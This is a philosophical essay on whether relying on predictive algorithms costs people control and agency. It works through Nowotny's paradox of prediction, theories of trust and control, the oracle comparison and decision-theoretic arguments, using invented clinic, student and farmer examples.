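# Control and trust in decisions made with AI: does relying on prediction cost people their agency?

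## The claim, and what trust, control and agency mean in it

A predictive algorithm is a computer program that uses records of past events to estimate how likely something is to happen. Hospitals, insurers, schools, unemployment offices and United States courts use such programs, mostly to identify who is likely to benefit from a decision or service. They do so because estimates make it easier to prepare for an uncertain future.

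The sociologist Helga Nowotny's *In AI We Trust* (2021) argues that, paradoxically, people who turn to AI for more control over an uncertain future end up with less say over it, because the predictions they act on shape what they do. Nowotny grants that predictions also help people cope with uncertainty and give them back some control over the future.

So the same habit is supposed to give people both more control and less. Whether both can be true depends on what the control is over.

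### From past records to a decision

Take a clinic that wants to know which of its patients will develop heart disease in the next ten years (the figures here are invented). The developers start with past records: 50,000 patients whose age, blood pressure and smoking habits the clinic noted ten years ago, and about whom it now knows who fell ill. They then fit a model. That is, they search for a weight for each of these facts, such that the weighted facts together come as close as possible to reproducing who fell ill and who did not. In one common type of model, logistic regression, the program multiplies each fact by its weight, adds everything up into a total z, and turns the total into a probability:

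p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A new patient's total is −2, which makes p about 0.12, so her score is 12 percent. Many newer systems use far more facts, and weights that nobody can read off and explain, but they follow the steps in the same order.

Somebody has to choose a rule to turn a score into a decision, for instance that the clinic prescribes tablets to everyone above 10 percent. The data alone don't determine that threshold. Suppose the clinic thinks that leaving someone untreated who would have fallen ill is nine times as bad as giving needless tablets to someone who would have stayed well. If p is the predicted probability of illness, treatment is worth it when 9p > 1 − p, or when p is above 10 percent. A patient who dreads side effects might put the ratio at four to one, which raises her threshold to 20 percent. With a score of 12 percent, she should decline the tablets, although the clinic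 would prescribe them under its own rule.

People can also easily read too much into the score. In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, Nowotny points out that such predictions extrapolate from past data and are only ever probabilities. She thinks people forget this partly because the algorithm gives each person their own prediction, whereas older statistics described averages and groups. But a score of 12 percent still means that about 12 in 100 people with similar records fell ill, and it can't be used to tell which 12.

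In the clinic so far, a model advises and a person acts. An AI agent is a program that also takes the action. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo developed an account of trust for such programs in *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010). She describes them as computational systems that adapt to changes in their environment and act on their own to achieve goals, without feelings or other mental states. Her examples, now dated, include refrigerators that order food online and a network of surveillance cameras in Chicago that looked for dangerous situations without a person watching the screens. A medical agent might read a patient's record, compute her score, book the appointment and send the prescription to the pharmacy without her ever seeing the 12 percent. When a model only advises, the patient or her doctor can disagree before anything happens, but an agent gives them that chance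 only if someone built it in.

### Control over what?

The patient can have or lack control over three things. Control over the decision means being able to make it or overrule it. Control over the outcome means being able to bring about the result the patient wants. Control over the system means being able to direct, correct or stop the algorithm.

The patient did not know that her risk was raised until she had a score. Now she can give up smoking and have her blood pressure monitored, which may lower her risk from 12 percent to 8. She has more control over the outcome because she wants to stay healthy and has better means of doing so. But suppose the clinic applies its 10 percent rule to everyone, and her insurer pays only for the treatment the rule assigns. She would have preferred to change her diet and come back in a year, and her doctor might well have agreed, but neither of them now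 chooses the treatment, so she has less control over the decision. She never had any control over the system. A vendor set the weights, the clinic set the threshold, and she may find it hard even to get a wrong blood-pressure reading removed from her record.

Agency is the capacity to act on one's own reasons and make a difference to what happens. The patient's dislike of side effects is a reason that used to affect her treatment but no longer does. She therefore has more control over her health but less agency in the choice of treatment, just as a train passenger can get to work sooner without being able to pick the route.

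A better result does not in itself give a person more control, however. The patient in the example gains control because she knows her risk and can act on it. If the clinic had added the tablets to her treatment without telling her, she would be healthier but no more in control than before, because the result would have been the same whatever she wanted.

Keeping the three apart removes the contradiction from Nowotny's claim, but it also makes the claim harder to establish. If people lose control over decisions but gain control over outcomes, many of them will think the trade a good one. Reliance on prediction defeats its own purpose only if people also lose some control over outcomes, since that control is what they wanted from prediction. Nowotny thinks they do lose it, because a prediction can change the thing it describes, which she calls performativity.

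### Reliance, trust, agency and autonomy

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one feels or believes about the system. Trust is a willingness to depend on another without checking every step, despite the risk of being let down. *The case for e-trust*, an article on trust in digital settings, defines trust similarly, as one agent deciding to depend on the foreseeable behaviour of another to get what it expects.

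People can rely on a system without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it, and both are common. A nurse who thinks a risk score is worthless still relies on it if her hospital requires her to follow it. A patient may trust an app completely and never open it. Usage figures measure reliance and opinion surveys measure something closer to trust, so neither can substitute for the other. Trust should be calibrated, meaning high where a system performs well and low where it does not, so more trust is not always better.

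Autonomy is governing oneself by aims and reasons one accepts as one's own. It differs from agency. A prisoner who is clear about her own aims has autonomy but very little agency, and the reverse is true of a gambler who despises his habit but is good at finding money for it. A patient who decides, after thinking about it, to let the clinic's rule choose her tablets gives up some agency over that choice. Philosophers disagree about whether she also gives up any autonomy.

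People did not have complete agency before algorithms were used either. Sociologists have long debated how much of people's behaviour comes from social structures (rules, roles, institutions) and how much from free choice. In *The Trust/Control Duality*, Guido Möllering (2005) takes a position he calls embedded agency, which most social theorists outside economics now share: structures constrain people, but people also make and change those structures through their actions. A patient without a risk score already depended on a doctor following guidelines that the patient had no part in writing. Any loss of agency has to be measured against that situation, not against one in which the patient decided everything herself.

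### Trust as a way of acting without knowing

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that people could hardly act without trust. In *Trust and Power*, he concluded that no one could endure facing the full complexity of the world, where anything is possible. Trust reduces the possibilities a person has to consider. She still does not know what will happen, but she can act because she disregards some of the bad possibilities.

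A prediction also narrows the possibilities, but using one still requires trust, even though a number can look like a replacement for it. The patient cannot check the weights or the 50,000 records herself, so to use the score she has to trust the people who produced it, or the institution that vouches for them. She now has some uncertainty about those people, although she is less uncertain about her heart than she was.

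Her feeling towards the clinic may not be trust in Luhmann's sense, however. Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, separated trust from confidence, though both are expectations that can fail. People on a Sunday walk are confident that cars will not leave the road and hit them. They do not weigh up the risk, because this rarely happens and they would not know what else to do. Trust requires an alternative, such as not buying the used car, or staying at home instead of hiring the babysitter. The possible damage must also be greater than the advantage sought, because otherwise the choice is ordinary calculation. People blame something outside themselves when confidence fails, but when trust fails they have to consider their own part in it and may regret their choice.

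Luhmann gives the example of a visit to the doctor, which a patient can see either as her own risky choice, and so a matter of trust, or as unavoidable confidence in the medical system. Trust and confidence can also turn into each other. He suggests that elections turn confidence in politicians into trust, at least for voters whose party wins, and that this trust becomes confidence again once people come to believe their votes change nothing. The same could happen in the clinic. Patients who accept a score are trusting if they could have refused it and still received good care. If every clinic in the region scores every patient, and no insurer will deal with those who object, patients have only confidence.

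Luhmann also expected a lack of trust and a lack of confidence to have different effects. People who lack trust hold back from actions such as investing or seeking early medication. People who lack confidence in a system they cannot leave keep taking part but feel alienated. On this account, many people could use predictive systems every day without trusting them. Nowotny writes that we seem to be on "an irreversible track of trusting them". In Luhmann's terms, trust that nobody can withdraw is close to confidence, and calling it trust overstates how much choice people have.

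One difficulty with Luhmann's test is that it depends on whether people perceive an alternative, so of two patients in the same clinic, one may be trusting and the other merely confident. People may also not think about trust in terms of risk and choice at all. In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Morten Frederiksen interviewed people about trust between persons and found that trust and risk looked more like separate ways of dealing with uncertainty than like parts of a single decision. His interviewees worked to keep risk contained so that trust could continue, relying on familiarity and adapting as they went. This counts against Luhmann's test as a description of how people think. It doesn't settle whether the patient could have done otherwise and what she would have had to give up, which matters more for deciding whether she has lost control than how the situation seems to her.

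### Do checks replace trust or support it?

Taddeo treats trust and supervision as substitutes. On her account trust is a property of relations between agents, which changes how they go about buying, communicating or delegating. A buyer who trusts a seller still buys, but skips the inquiries. Trust saves effort in two ways: the one who trusts does not do the task, and does not watch the other do it. Taddeo puts this into an equation,

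y = (1 − 2x)³

where x is the share of its resources that an agent spends on a task it has handed over, and y is its level of trust. An agent that spends nothing has full trust, y = 1. At a quarter of its resources trust is down to about 0.13, at half it is zero, and at full effort it is −1, complete distrust. The equation is a stipulation and does not summarise any measurements. Taddeo lets the power vary with how friendly the surroundings are, and she built the model for rational programs that deal with one another. But she means the basic idea to cover people as well, and Donatella Donati (2024), in *Human-AI interactions*, quotes a later remark of hers that people have come to trust digital technologies with important tasks "by delegating and refraining from supervision".

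If that is what trust is, then the more the clinic trusts its model, the less anyone there looks at what the model does. The clinic loses control over the system as its trust grows, even when that trust is well deserved.

Möllering disagrees that there is a trade-off. He asks how people come to expect good behaviour from someone who could hurt them. He calls this expectation control when it rests on the rules and structures that bind the other person, and trust when it rests on that person's good will. Control in this sense constrains the other party, so it is closest to control over the system. He thinks neither is enough by itself, because rules always leave some freedom that a person could abuse, and people can recognise good will only against a background of rules. Some doubt therefore remains, and people get past it by what he calls suspension, a leap of faith that sets the doubt aside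 without removing it.

Möllering illustrates this with a book deal. In 1999 the German publisher Heiner Lindner negotiated for the memoirs of Oskar Lafontaine, who had just resigned as finance minister, and they reached an agreement by telephone. The custom of the trade was that bidding should then stop, and Lindner, who thought of Lafontaine as a friend, regarded the signature as a formality that could wait until they next met. He lost the book. His trust had relied on the custom, and because of that trust he had been willing to do without a signed contract. The story comes from Lindner's own diary, and Lafontaine rejected the accusations in it, so it is weak evidence of what happened, but it serves well enough for Möllering's purpose of showing how one person formed his expectations. Möllering also admits that his theory may be better at describing than at explaining.

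*Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) offers a way to accept both accounts by distinguishing strict trust from broad trust. Strict trust is trust in another agent's own willingness and competence. Control is opposed to it, because people who check on an agent are not trusting it in this sense. Broad trust is whatever it takes to be prepared to rely on someone, and guarantees and checks can supply part of it when strict trust falls short. The paper also distinguishes control that aims to prevent a mistake from control that aims to limit the damage after one. In the clinic, auditing the model before it goes into use would be an example of prevention, and allowing a doctor to cancel a prescription would limit the damage. The paper concludes that control can raise or lower trust, depending on circumstances, and that it creates a new need for trust in the check and in whoever carries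 it out.

I find nothing in Taddeo's model that rules this out. Her agents trust only those whose ratio of successful actions to all actions is above a threshold, and someone or something has to observe and record those successes and failures. So checking and trusting compete for effort on any one task, but over a longer period the checks provide the grounds for trust. A clinic that audited its model last year has a reason not to look over every score this year, though that reason weakens if it never audits again.

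Research on organisations has not settled how often control supports trust and how often it drives trust out. Möllering cites a review that found about as many examples of each, and Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations*, were still proposing a framework to bring the findings together. The answer matters for the paradox because, if trust always reduces supervision, people who rely on prediction will tend to lose control over the system however well it works. They can avoid that loss if checks can keep pace with reliance.

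People who accept these distinctions still hold three main views about what prediction does to human agency. Nowotny argues that relying on prediction reduces people's agency over the future, because they begin to conform to what the algorithms predict. The opposite view is that better prediction gives people more control, because they can prepare for likely events or prevent them. The third is that prediction shifts control, chiefly from the people the models score to those who own the models and set the rules.

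## The view that relying on prediction reduces agency over the future

Nowotny came to predictive algorithms through the study of time and uncertainty. In the late 1980s she argued that the boundary between present and future was dissolving, because science and technology kept making options available that had seemed distant. She returned to the theme in a 2020 lecture, *Life in the Digital Time Machine*, and reused its title for the first chapter of *In AI We Trust*. By then she thought predictive algorithms had dissolved the boundary further, since a forecast about next year changes what people do this year.

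She calls the result the paradox of prediction. Between the book's introduction and her later overview of it, Nowotny gives an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. People want to know the future. Nearly every civilisation had oracles or diviners, and people today are just as keen to prepare for what is coming.
2. An algorithm produces a forecast about one particular person, who finds it reassuring. Even a bad forecast is a relief to her, because at least she knows what will happen.
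3. She forgets that the forecast is a probability drawn from past data. It looks objective because it is mathematical, and often not even experts can see how the algorithm arrived at it, so she credits the algorithm with knowledge it does not have. She may come to feel that it knows her better than she knows herself.
4. She adjusts her behaviour in advance to what she now expects.
5. Her adjustment makes the predicted outcome likelier, and a mere possibility turns into a fact.
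6. As more people live this way, they stop seeing the future as something they can shape. Possibilities that would have departed from the past drop out of view.

Suppose a student learns from her university's advising software that she has a 30 percent chance of passing first-year physics. She takes this to mean that she will fail, stops going to the problem classes, and fails. If enough students with similar records react the same way, only 20 percent of them pass instead of 30. Next year's model, fitted to the new records, gives the next such student a 20 percent chance. Anyone who compares the old forecasts with the results will find little sign that the forecasts did any harm.

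This student wanted to pass, and reading the forecast made that less likely. She lost some control over the outcome, and that kind of loss would make relying on prediction self-defeating. Conforming to a prediction does not always reduce control. *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?* (Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni, 2024) describes shopping algorithms that offer customers things before they have thought of wanting them. A customer who buys a raincoat this way and likes it has made the prediction come true, but it is hard to say what control she has lost. Nowotny's argument is most convincing when people dread the predicted outcome, or when the prediction stops them from finding something they would have liked better.

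### The open future

The last step of the argument depends on a claim about history. For most of the past, Nowotny writes, people believed that God, the gods, destiny or chance had settled the future. They came to see it as partly theirs to shape only in the last few centuries, as science and technology began to change daily life and Enlightenment ideas spread. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck, who gave this thesis its best-known form, dated the change to between about 1750 and 1850.

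Koselleck's idea, as Esposito and colleagues explain it, was that people's expectations diverged from their experience. Where children live much as their grandparents did, experience and history are good guides to the future. Once each generation expects a world unlike the last one, the old lessons stop applying. Around 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville complained that the past no longer threw light on the future and that the mind wandered in darkness.

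Esposito, a sociologist who builds on Luhmann's work, illustrates the difference with Aristotle's example of a sea battle. Aristotle held that a battle must either happen tomorrow or not happen, though neither outcome is necessary by itself. People in his day could only wait and see. People in modern societies ask whether they should risk bringing the battle about. The future became both harder to know and possible to influence because it depended on decisions that nobody had made yet.

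People then needed a way to make those decisions, and from the eighteenth century they used probability. To explain what probability can and can't do, Luhmann distinguished the "present future", which is the future as people imagine or calculate it today, from the "future present", which is what actually happens when the day comes. A 37 percent chance of a battle belongs to the present future, and measures how much the observer knows now. When the day comes, there is either a battle or no battle. Someone who plans with probabilities understands this difference and accepts that a sound decision may turn out badly. The student in the physics course confuses the two, because she treats a measure of what the university knew about her in September as if it were her result in June.

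Nowotny fears that if enough people make this mistake, they risk "returning to a deterministic world, one in which the future has already been set". That could mean either that the future becomes fixed or that people come to think it is. The mechanism she describes supports only the second reading. If a prediction comes true because people acted on it, their actions made a difference, and the prediction would have been false if they had acted otherwise. They have lost the belief that they could have acted otherwise, along with whatever they would have achieved by keeping it, but people can reverse this loss.

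The contrast between a fixed and an open future also oversimplifies the history. Greek philosophers and medieval theologians argued at length about events that might or might not happen. People who consulted diviners did not always take the answer as final, and Esposito and colleagues mention rituals by which people tried to get an unfavourable fate revised. They trace today's return of the idea of destiny largely to the threat of catastrophes such as runaway climate change, rather than to algorithms. When such a catastrophe is possible, decision makers can't excuse themselves afterwards by saying that the odds were good, and many people, especially young ones, feel that they face a fate which their own societies are bringing about. If the sense of an open future is fading, predictive software is at most one of the causes. A gloomier public mood is therefore not in itself evidence for Nowotny's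 paradox. She would probably agree that software is not the only cause, since she treats the ecological crisis and digital technology as two transformations that belong together.

### Why a correct prediction is not enough

Nowotny worries less about inaccurate predictions than about people following forecasts they do not understand. Noreen Herzfeld of St. John's School of Theology in Minnesota, who reviewed Nowotny's book, quotes her as fearing "a closed and deterministic world run by efficient prediction machines" whose workings stay obscure and whose influence nobody questions.

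Understanding matters to agency because a person who wants to change an outcome has to know what causes it, and a model can predict well without containing that information. Suppose a heart-disease model gives weight to how often patients see a doctor, since people who feel unwell make more appointments. A patient who cancelled all her appointments would lower her score without making her heart any healthier. If she knows that smoking damages arteries, she can act on that knowledge, but if she knows only her score, she can only worry about it or follow instructions.

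*Predicting the past* (2023), a philosophical critique of predictive analytics, makes the same distinction. It lists realities that forecasting tools do not account for, including that propensity is not causality and that no set of categories fully captures an individual. Kahn (2018), in *Omens and algorithms*, reports a lecture in which Esposito made a similar point. Esposito said that scientists want to explain why something happens, whereas people who use divination or algorithmic prediction want only to know what will happen, so that they can plant, go to war or stop a fraudulent payment in time.

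But agency may take less understanding than this suggests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and their patients still had more control over their headaches because they knew what would happen if they took it. A person can know the effect of an action without knowing the mechanism behind it, and researchers can learn that effect from trials even when the model is opaque. Esposito and colleagues point to medical tests that predict whether a given treatment would work in a given patient. They also report that designers can often make a model more accurate if they do not have to make it comprehensible. So Nowotny has a good case against a risk score that comes with no indication of what would change it. Her case against opaque predictions in general is weaker, since some of them include the effect of an action, which is what a person needs to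 know in order to act.

### Algorithms and oracles

Nowotny uses Esposito's comparison between predictive algorithms and oracles to explain why a personal forecast makes people forget about probabilities. An oracle also told each client their own destiny. Esposito and colleagues develop the comparison much further and find three similarities.

Ancient prophecies and algorithmic predictions are both performative, meaning that they can affect what they forecast. Oedipus fulfilled the prophecy about himself by trying to escape it, and a shopper fulfils an algorithm's prediction when she buys what the shop offered her because of it. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when police step in before a predicted crime. Both kinds of forecast are also about individuals. Ancient clients wanted to know whether their own next child would be a boy, or have a big nose, rather than hear about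 averages. The predictive-analytics author Eric Siegel contrasts a conventional forecast, which estimates how many ice cream cones people in Nebraska will buy next month, with predictive software, which identifies the Nebraskans most likely to be holding one. Both kinds are also opaque. Ancient clients thought it presumptuous to expect to follow the gods' reasoning, and programmers often can't follow how the systems they have built reach their predictions.

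The similarity in individuality is weaker than it seems, because a forecast about one Nebraskan, like the heart patient's score, is based on other people's records. Esposito and colleagues go too far when they say that algorithmic predictions give precise indications for a single case rather than trends in a population. Nowotny is more careful, because she describes the personal certainty as an illusion.

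Ancient diviners and data scientists also make different assumptions about the future. According to Kahn, divination assumed that the future already existed and that the gods knew it, so a true prophecy confirmed the order of the world. An algorithm extends present data without accounting for what will happen once people act on its output, and its accuracy proves only that the data contained a pattern. This difference weakens the case for fearing a return to determinism, because people can use predictive software every day without believing that anyone already knows the future.

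The comparison does not show that people lose agency, and Esposito and colleagues do not use it to argue that they do. Statisticians always found it a nuisance that forecasts altered behaviour, applied poorly to individuals and were hard to follow. Esposito and colleagues think that designers of algorithms can make use of all three traits, since a forecast that changes what people do is useful to anyone who wants to change the future. But in *Unpredictability*, Esposito (2020) also warned that algorithmic forecasts can lead to self-fulfilling circles and to pre-emptive policies that limit what can happen later. She added that a correct forecast may still be ineffective.

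### Prediction as a ritual

The communication scholar Sun-ha Hong makes a related argument that does not depend on predictions coming true. In *Predictions Without Futures*, Hong (2022) agrees with Nowotny that the open future was a central idea of modernity and that current technology is closing it, but he is more critical of the idea itself. He argues that the promise that human beings would determine their own future was also an order to bring everything under control. Hong sees the confidence that Nowotny wants people to recover as part of what led to the present situation.

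Hong borrows the word "cosmogram" from religious studies for a model of the whole world that shows people how facts and values fit together. He argues that prediction has become such a model, and that people who accept it can conceive of social problems only as things to calculate and control. To give an example that is not Hong's, someone who thinks this way about truancy will ask which pupils are about to stop coming to school, and is less likely to ask whether the school is worth going to. Full control never arrives, but this does not discredit the model, because its supporters can always say that control will come later. Demonstrations, which Hong compares to rituals, do more to sustain the belief than accurate forecasts do.

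Old ideas can survive in this way behind what looks like constant change. *Technofutures in Stasis* (Hong, 2021) examines visions of the smart office and the robot vacuum cleaner, which companies have repeatedly presented as the future. These visions carry old assumptions about who does which work, including assumptions about women and housework. In a talk on the same theme, *Predictions Without Futures / Of Cosmograms and Clockwork*, Hong called this pattern "stasis through disruption".

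Hong's account covers a case that Nowotny's leaves out. Nowotny argues that people lose agency when predictions influence them and come true. On Hong's account, they could lose it in a school where the truancy model was no better than guessing, if the staff had stopped considering anything except prediction. Neither a good forecast nor a bad one would count against his argument, which makes it harder to refute, though that is not entirely an advantage. Esposito and colleagues agree with him that the value of algorithmic prediction does not lie mainly in getting the future right, but they say that its purpose is to help people make the decisions in front of them. Evidence of what organisations do after learning that a predictive tool has not improved their decisions could help to settle this disagreement. Keeping the tool would support Hong's explanation, while usually dropping it would support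 Esposito's.

### Who has to believe the prediction?

Nowotny's mechanism works only if people believe what they are told. She admits that a belief may not be strong enough to make someone act, and the COVID-19 pandemic is a difficult example for her argument. Scientists had long expected a pandemic, and their ordinary epidemiological models were enough to warn of one without any predictive algorithm, but governments were still unprepared. She asks whether people trust a predictive algorithm because it reaches them personally, while they distrust the impersonal system behind it.

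If she is right, the paradox applies to health scores and shopping recommendations but barely to forecasts about epidemics or the climate, which people heed too little. Societies would have had more control in 2020 if they had relied more on the forecasts available to them. Experimenters can test how readily people believe predictions about themselves, and claims about the paradox should go no further than the results support.

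People who believe a prediction can also respond to it in different ways. The clinic's patient may believe her 12 percent score and quit smoking, which makes the predicted illness less likely. Nowotny writes that people believe algorithms about their health risks and about the need to change how they live. But she also thinks that people forget about the probability and come to believe that the disease will occur. A patient who believed that might see no point in quitting. Both patients rely on the score, but only the second loses agency by doing so, because she forgets that the figure is a probability and that it can change. Nowotny similarly writes that the paradox arises when people forget that human beings made these technologies. But then the loss of agency comes from misunderstanding prediction, and better explanations might prevent it.

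Nowotny's own book contains a larger example of reliance on prediction without fatalism. On her regular visits to Singapore, she found a country that used every digital tool it could and talked about the future more than any other she knew. Its officials treated the future as uncertain, debated it, planned for contingencies and were determined to shape it. This is only a visitor's impression, but it suggests that a society can forecast constantly without concluding that the outcome is settled.

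A more serious difficulty is that people often never see the predictions that affect them most. An unemployment office might score its clients on how likely they are to find work and spend its training budget on those with middling scores. A man with a low score gets no course and is still unemployed a year later. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, as the sociologist Robert Merton used the term, but the man could not have believed the prediction or adjusted to it, because he did not know about it. He may have applied for jobs every day. It was the official who acted on the score, either believing it or following a rule that used it.

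The loss of agency is even clearer in court. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody because software rates him as likely to commit another crime, he cannot commit it while detained, and nobody will find out whether he would have if released. Detention has reduced his options without his conforming to any prediction. This resembles the pre-emptive policies Esposito had in mind.

Nowotny mentions both of these uses. She also briefly suggests a second explanation for the loss of control, that machines will monitor people and limit what they can do. This explanation fits the man at the unemployment office much better than one based on reassurance and belief, and it applies equally to AI agents that act on a score without showing it to anyone. Her conclusion that people have less say over the future can therefore still hold even if the psychological steps in her argument fail.

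The paradox is harder to defend. She says that "we" use AI to increase our control and that it reduces our agency, but reliance defeats its own purpose only if the people who gain control are also the people who lose agency. This is true in the physics course, where the student wanted to know how she would do and the answer harmed her. But the unemployment office wanted to spend its budget efficiently and may well have succeeded, while the client lost agency. That isn't a paradox, because one party gained control in a way that harmed another. Writers such as Shoshana Zuboff and Carissa Véliz put this pattern at the centre of their work.

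A defender of Nowotny could answer that "we" means a whole society. Citizens set up and fund courts and job offices, and want them to deal with uncertainty well. If those institutions sort people according to the past, society gets a future that resembles the past more closely than its members would have chosen. *Predicting the past* gives this version a political basis by arguing that democracies have to reconcile their wish to anticipate the future with respect for its openness. This answer is reasonable, but it requires evidence about institutions, such as whether people move between jobs, neighbourhoods and income groups less often after scoring becomes common. A psychologist's finding that individuals conform to their scores would not establish it.

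### Wisdom, care and regulation

Nowotny's remedy is wisdom. At a conference on the future of AI, she recounts, the organisers had an AI write a haiku for each discussion group. She disliked her group's haiku and wrote her own, ending with the line "future needs wisdom". In practice, wisdom means having the courage to embrace uncertainty and knowing the limits of what algorithms can do. According to Herzfeld, it also means a new ethos in AI research that accepts ambiguity and draws on the humanities and cultural heritage.

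Herzfeld calls this a reasonable and even vital request, but she finds Nowotny vague about how to meet it. She asks how AI programs could embrace ambiguity and still be useful, and whose cultural heritage they should embrace, given how far they already lean towards the West. She agrees with Nowotny that current attempts to build ethics into AI reduce it to a checklist, but complains that the book offers little alternative. She also criticises the book's structure, saying that the closing chapter on the pandemic reads like an appendix and that Nowotny opens with the Anthropocene but never considers how much energy and water AI uses.

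The question about ambiguity has at least a partial answer. People find a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain useful without taking it for a certainty. A university could tell the physics student how many students with her record passed after going to the problem classes, and how many passed without going. That would be more ambiguous than a single score, but more useful to her. The question about cultural heritage is harder, and Nowotny's appeal to wisdom does not settle it.

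Nowotny has gone some way towards more definite proposals, though not in reply to Herzfeld. The publisher's description of the book, which accompanies Limorenko's interview with her for the New Books Network, refers to taking back control and turning it into care. In *AI as an Agent of Change*, slides for a Vienna conference, Nowotny (2023) asked who controls agency and answered that regulation is necessary. The choice between wisdom and regulation depends on why people lose agency. If they mistake probabilities for facts, they need education and clearer forecasts. Neither would help the client of the unemployment office, who needs a legal right to see and contest his score.

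Since then Nowotny has shifted her attention from forecasts to generative AI. Her conference paper *AI and the illusion of control* (2024) describes how people's idea of controlling a technology has widened. At first it was enough that a machine worked. Industrial countries then added the safety and health of the workers who used it, and later the protection of the environment. She thinks control of AI should extend to its effects on people's cognitive and mental abilities, including effects that nobody can foresee, and that the heads of large companies who deny this are under an illusion of control. In the 2021 book she attributed the illusion mainly to the users of predictions. She returned to prediction in October 2025, in a public lecture for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna. The institute's announcement of the lecture, *Future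 requires wisdom*, contrasts a world in which the future was reserved for the gods with one in which people entrust it to predictive algorithms.

In her 2021 book, Nowotny argued that people lose agency when they attribute agency to machines and forget who made them, and she treated the question as closed. The 2024 paper reopens it. The paper ends by asking whether our ancestors, who believed they shared the cosmos with "meta-persons" such as spirits and gods, were really living in an illusion, and what it will mean to live alongside "digital Others". If people can treat machines as something like persons and still run their own lives, attributing agency to an algorithm does less harm than Nowotny argued in 2021.

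## The view that better prediction gives people more control

Economists who study decisions usually start with someone who has to act before knowing the outcome. A farmer has to sow before the rains come, and a bank has to approve or decline a card payment before it knows whether a thief is making it. A better forecast helps both get the result they want. On this view, people who rely on prediction gain control over outcomes without giving up control over the decision.

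The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) apply this view to AI in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They argue that recent advances in AI have made prediction cheap, and they ask how this affects the other parts of a decision.

### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction is estimating which situation the decision maker is in. Judgment is working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation, which is a narrower definition than most people would use. In their notation, the decision maker looks for the action x with the highest average payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the situation she does not yet know. A model improves her probabilities for θ. They assume that people have to think to discover the payoffs, which takes time, whereas textbooks treat the payoffs as known.

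A bank will refuse a card payment it knows is fraudulent. Usually it knows only the probability of fraud, so it must also decide how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with losing money to a thief. The heart clinic made the same kind of judgment when it decided that a missed illness was nine times as bad as needless tablets. In radiology, a program might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being there. Someone still has to decide whether those odds justify a biopsy.

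An invented case based on their model shows why the two go together. A patient has one of two illnesses, each equally likely. Going without treatment is worth 50 to her. A harsh drug would be worth either 100 or nothing, depending on the illness and on how much she minds the side effects. Before she has thought about whether the drug is worth the side effects, she gives it a 40 percent chance of being worth 100, whichever illness she has. That makes it worth 40 on average, so she goes without. A test that identifies her illness would not change her decision, because she would still not know whether the drug was worth taking for that illness.

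Suppose she does work out what the drug is worth to her for each illness, but has no test to show which illness she has. She gains from the drug only if it is worth 100 to her in both cases, which happens 16 percent of the time, and her average rises to 58. If she also has the test, she can take the drug whenever it suits the illness she has, and her average is 70. Judgment adds 8 to her average without the test and 20 with it, so better prediction makes judgment more valuable.

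Prediction also saves people from thinking about situations that will not arise. Someone who can't predict which of many situations she will face tends to settle for a default action that is tolerable in most of them. Prediction lets her fit her actions to her circumstances, so her own reasons affect more of what she does. If this is right, prediction increases agency as well as control over outcomes.

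Those who make this argument acknowledge its limits. In their model, some people judge so efficiently that they would think through both situations even without a forecast, and prediction benefits them less as their judgment improves. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) also found, in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that better prediction makes some types of judgment more valuable and others less so. They showed that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions.

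Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also assumed that only people can judge, since in 2019 they saw no way for an AI to work out the payoffs that matter to a person. That assumption is less safe if programs can infer what people want from their past behavior, as shopping algorithms try to. The model also does not determine whose judgment will count. They wonder whether radiologists will go on deciding about biopsies or whether another doctor will, but they do not claim that the patient will decide.

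### Why free information should not hurt

The economists' case relies on older results. In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every decision maker. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof that free information cannot lower the expected payoff of someone who can ignore it.

A hypothetical farmer has to choose whether to plant early or late. The rains come early with probability 0.6, and her harvest pays as follows (the numbers are invented).

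| | Rains come early | Rains come late |
|---|---|---|
| Plant early | 100 | 20 |
| Plant late | 60 | 70 |

Without a forecast, planting early pays 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 on average, and planting late pays 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 64, so she plants early.

Now she gets a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever way the rains turn out. It will be for early rains with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. When it is, the chance of early rains rises to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86 percent, and she plants early and expects about 88.6. When the forecast is for late rains, the chance of early rains falls to about 27 percent. Planting early would then pay about 41.8 and planting late about 67.3, so she plants late. Her average over both forecasts is

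0.56 × 88.6 + 0.44 × 67.3 ≈ 79.2

The forecast is worth 11.2 to her. A perfect forecast would bring her average to 88.

Good's proof generalises this. For any set of actions a, situations θ and forecasts s,

E[ max over a of E(u(a, θ) | s) ] ≥ max over a of E(u(a, θ))

The left side is what she expects if she waits for the forecast and then picks the best action, and the right side is what she expects if she picks one action now. The left side can never be smaller, because she can always ignore the forecast. If the forecast were right only 52 percent of the time, she would plant early whatever the forecast, and still expect 68.

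She does better with the forecast on average, but not every year. In 8 years out of 100 she will plant early because of a wrong forecast and get only 20. In another 12 she will plant late when the rains come early, and get 60 instead of 100. Someone who remembers only those years might conclude that the forecast took control away from her.

### Where the result can fail

The proof assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. That holds for rain, but the student gave up on physics after reading that she would probably fail. Her chance of passing depended on whether she read the forecast, so there was no fixed probability to estimate.

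Information can also hurt a group by preventing its members from sharing risks. In the University of Cologne's *The Future of Prediction*, a summary of her research project, Esposito points out that shared uncertainty about the future is a resource. Fire insurance is an example, though not one she gives there. People can share the cost of fires because nobody knows whose house will burn. If everyone knew in advance, no insurer would cover the unlucky owners at a price worth paying.

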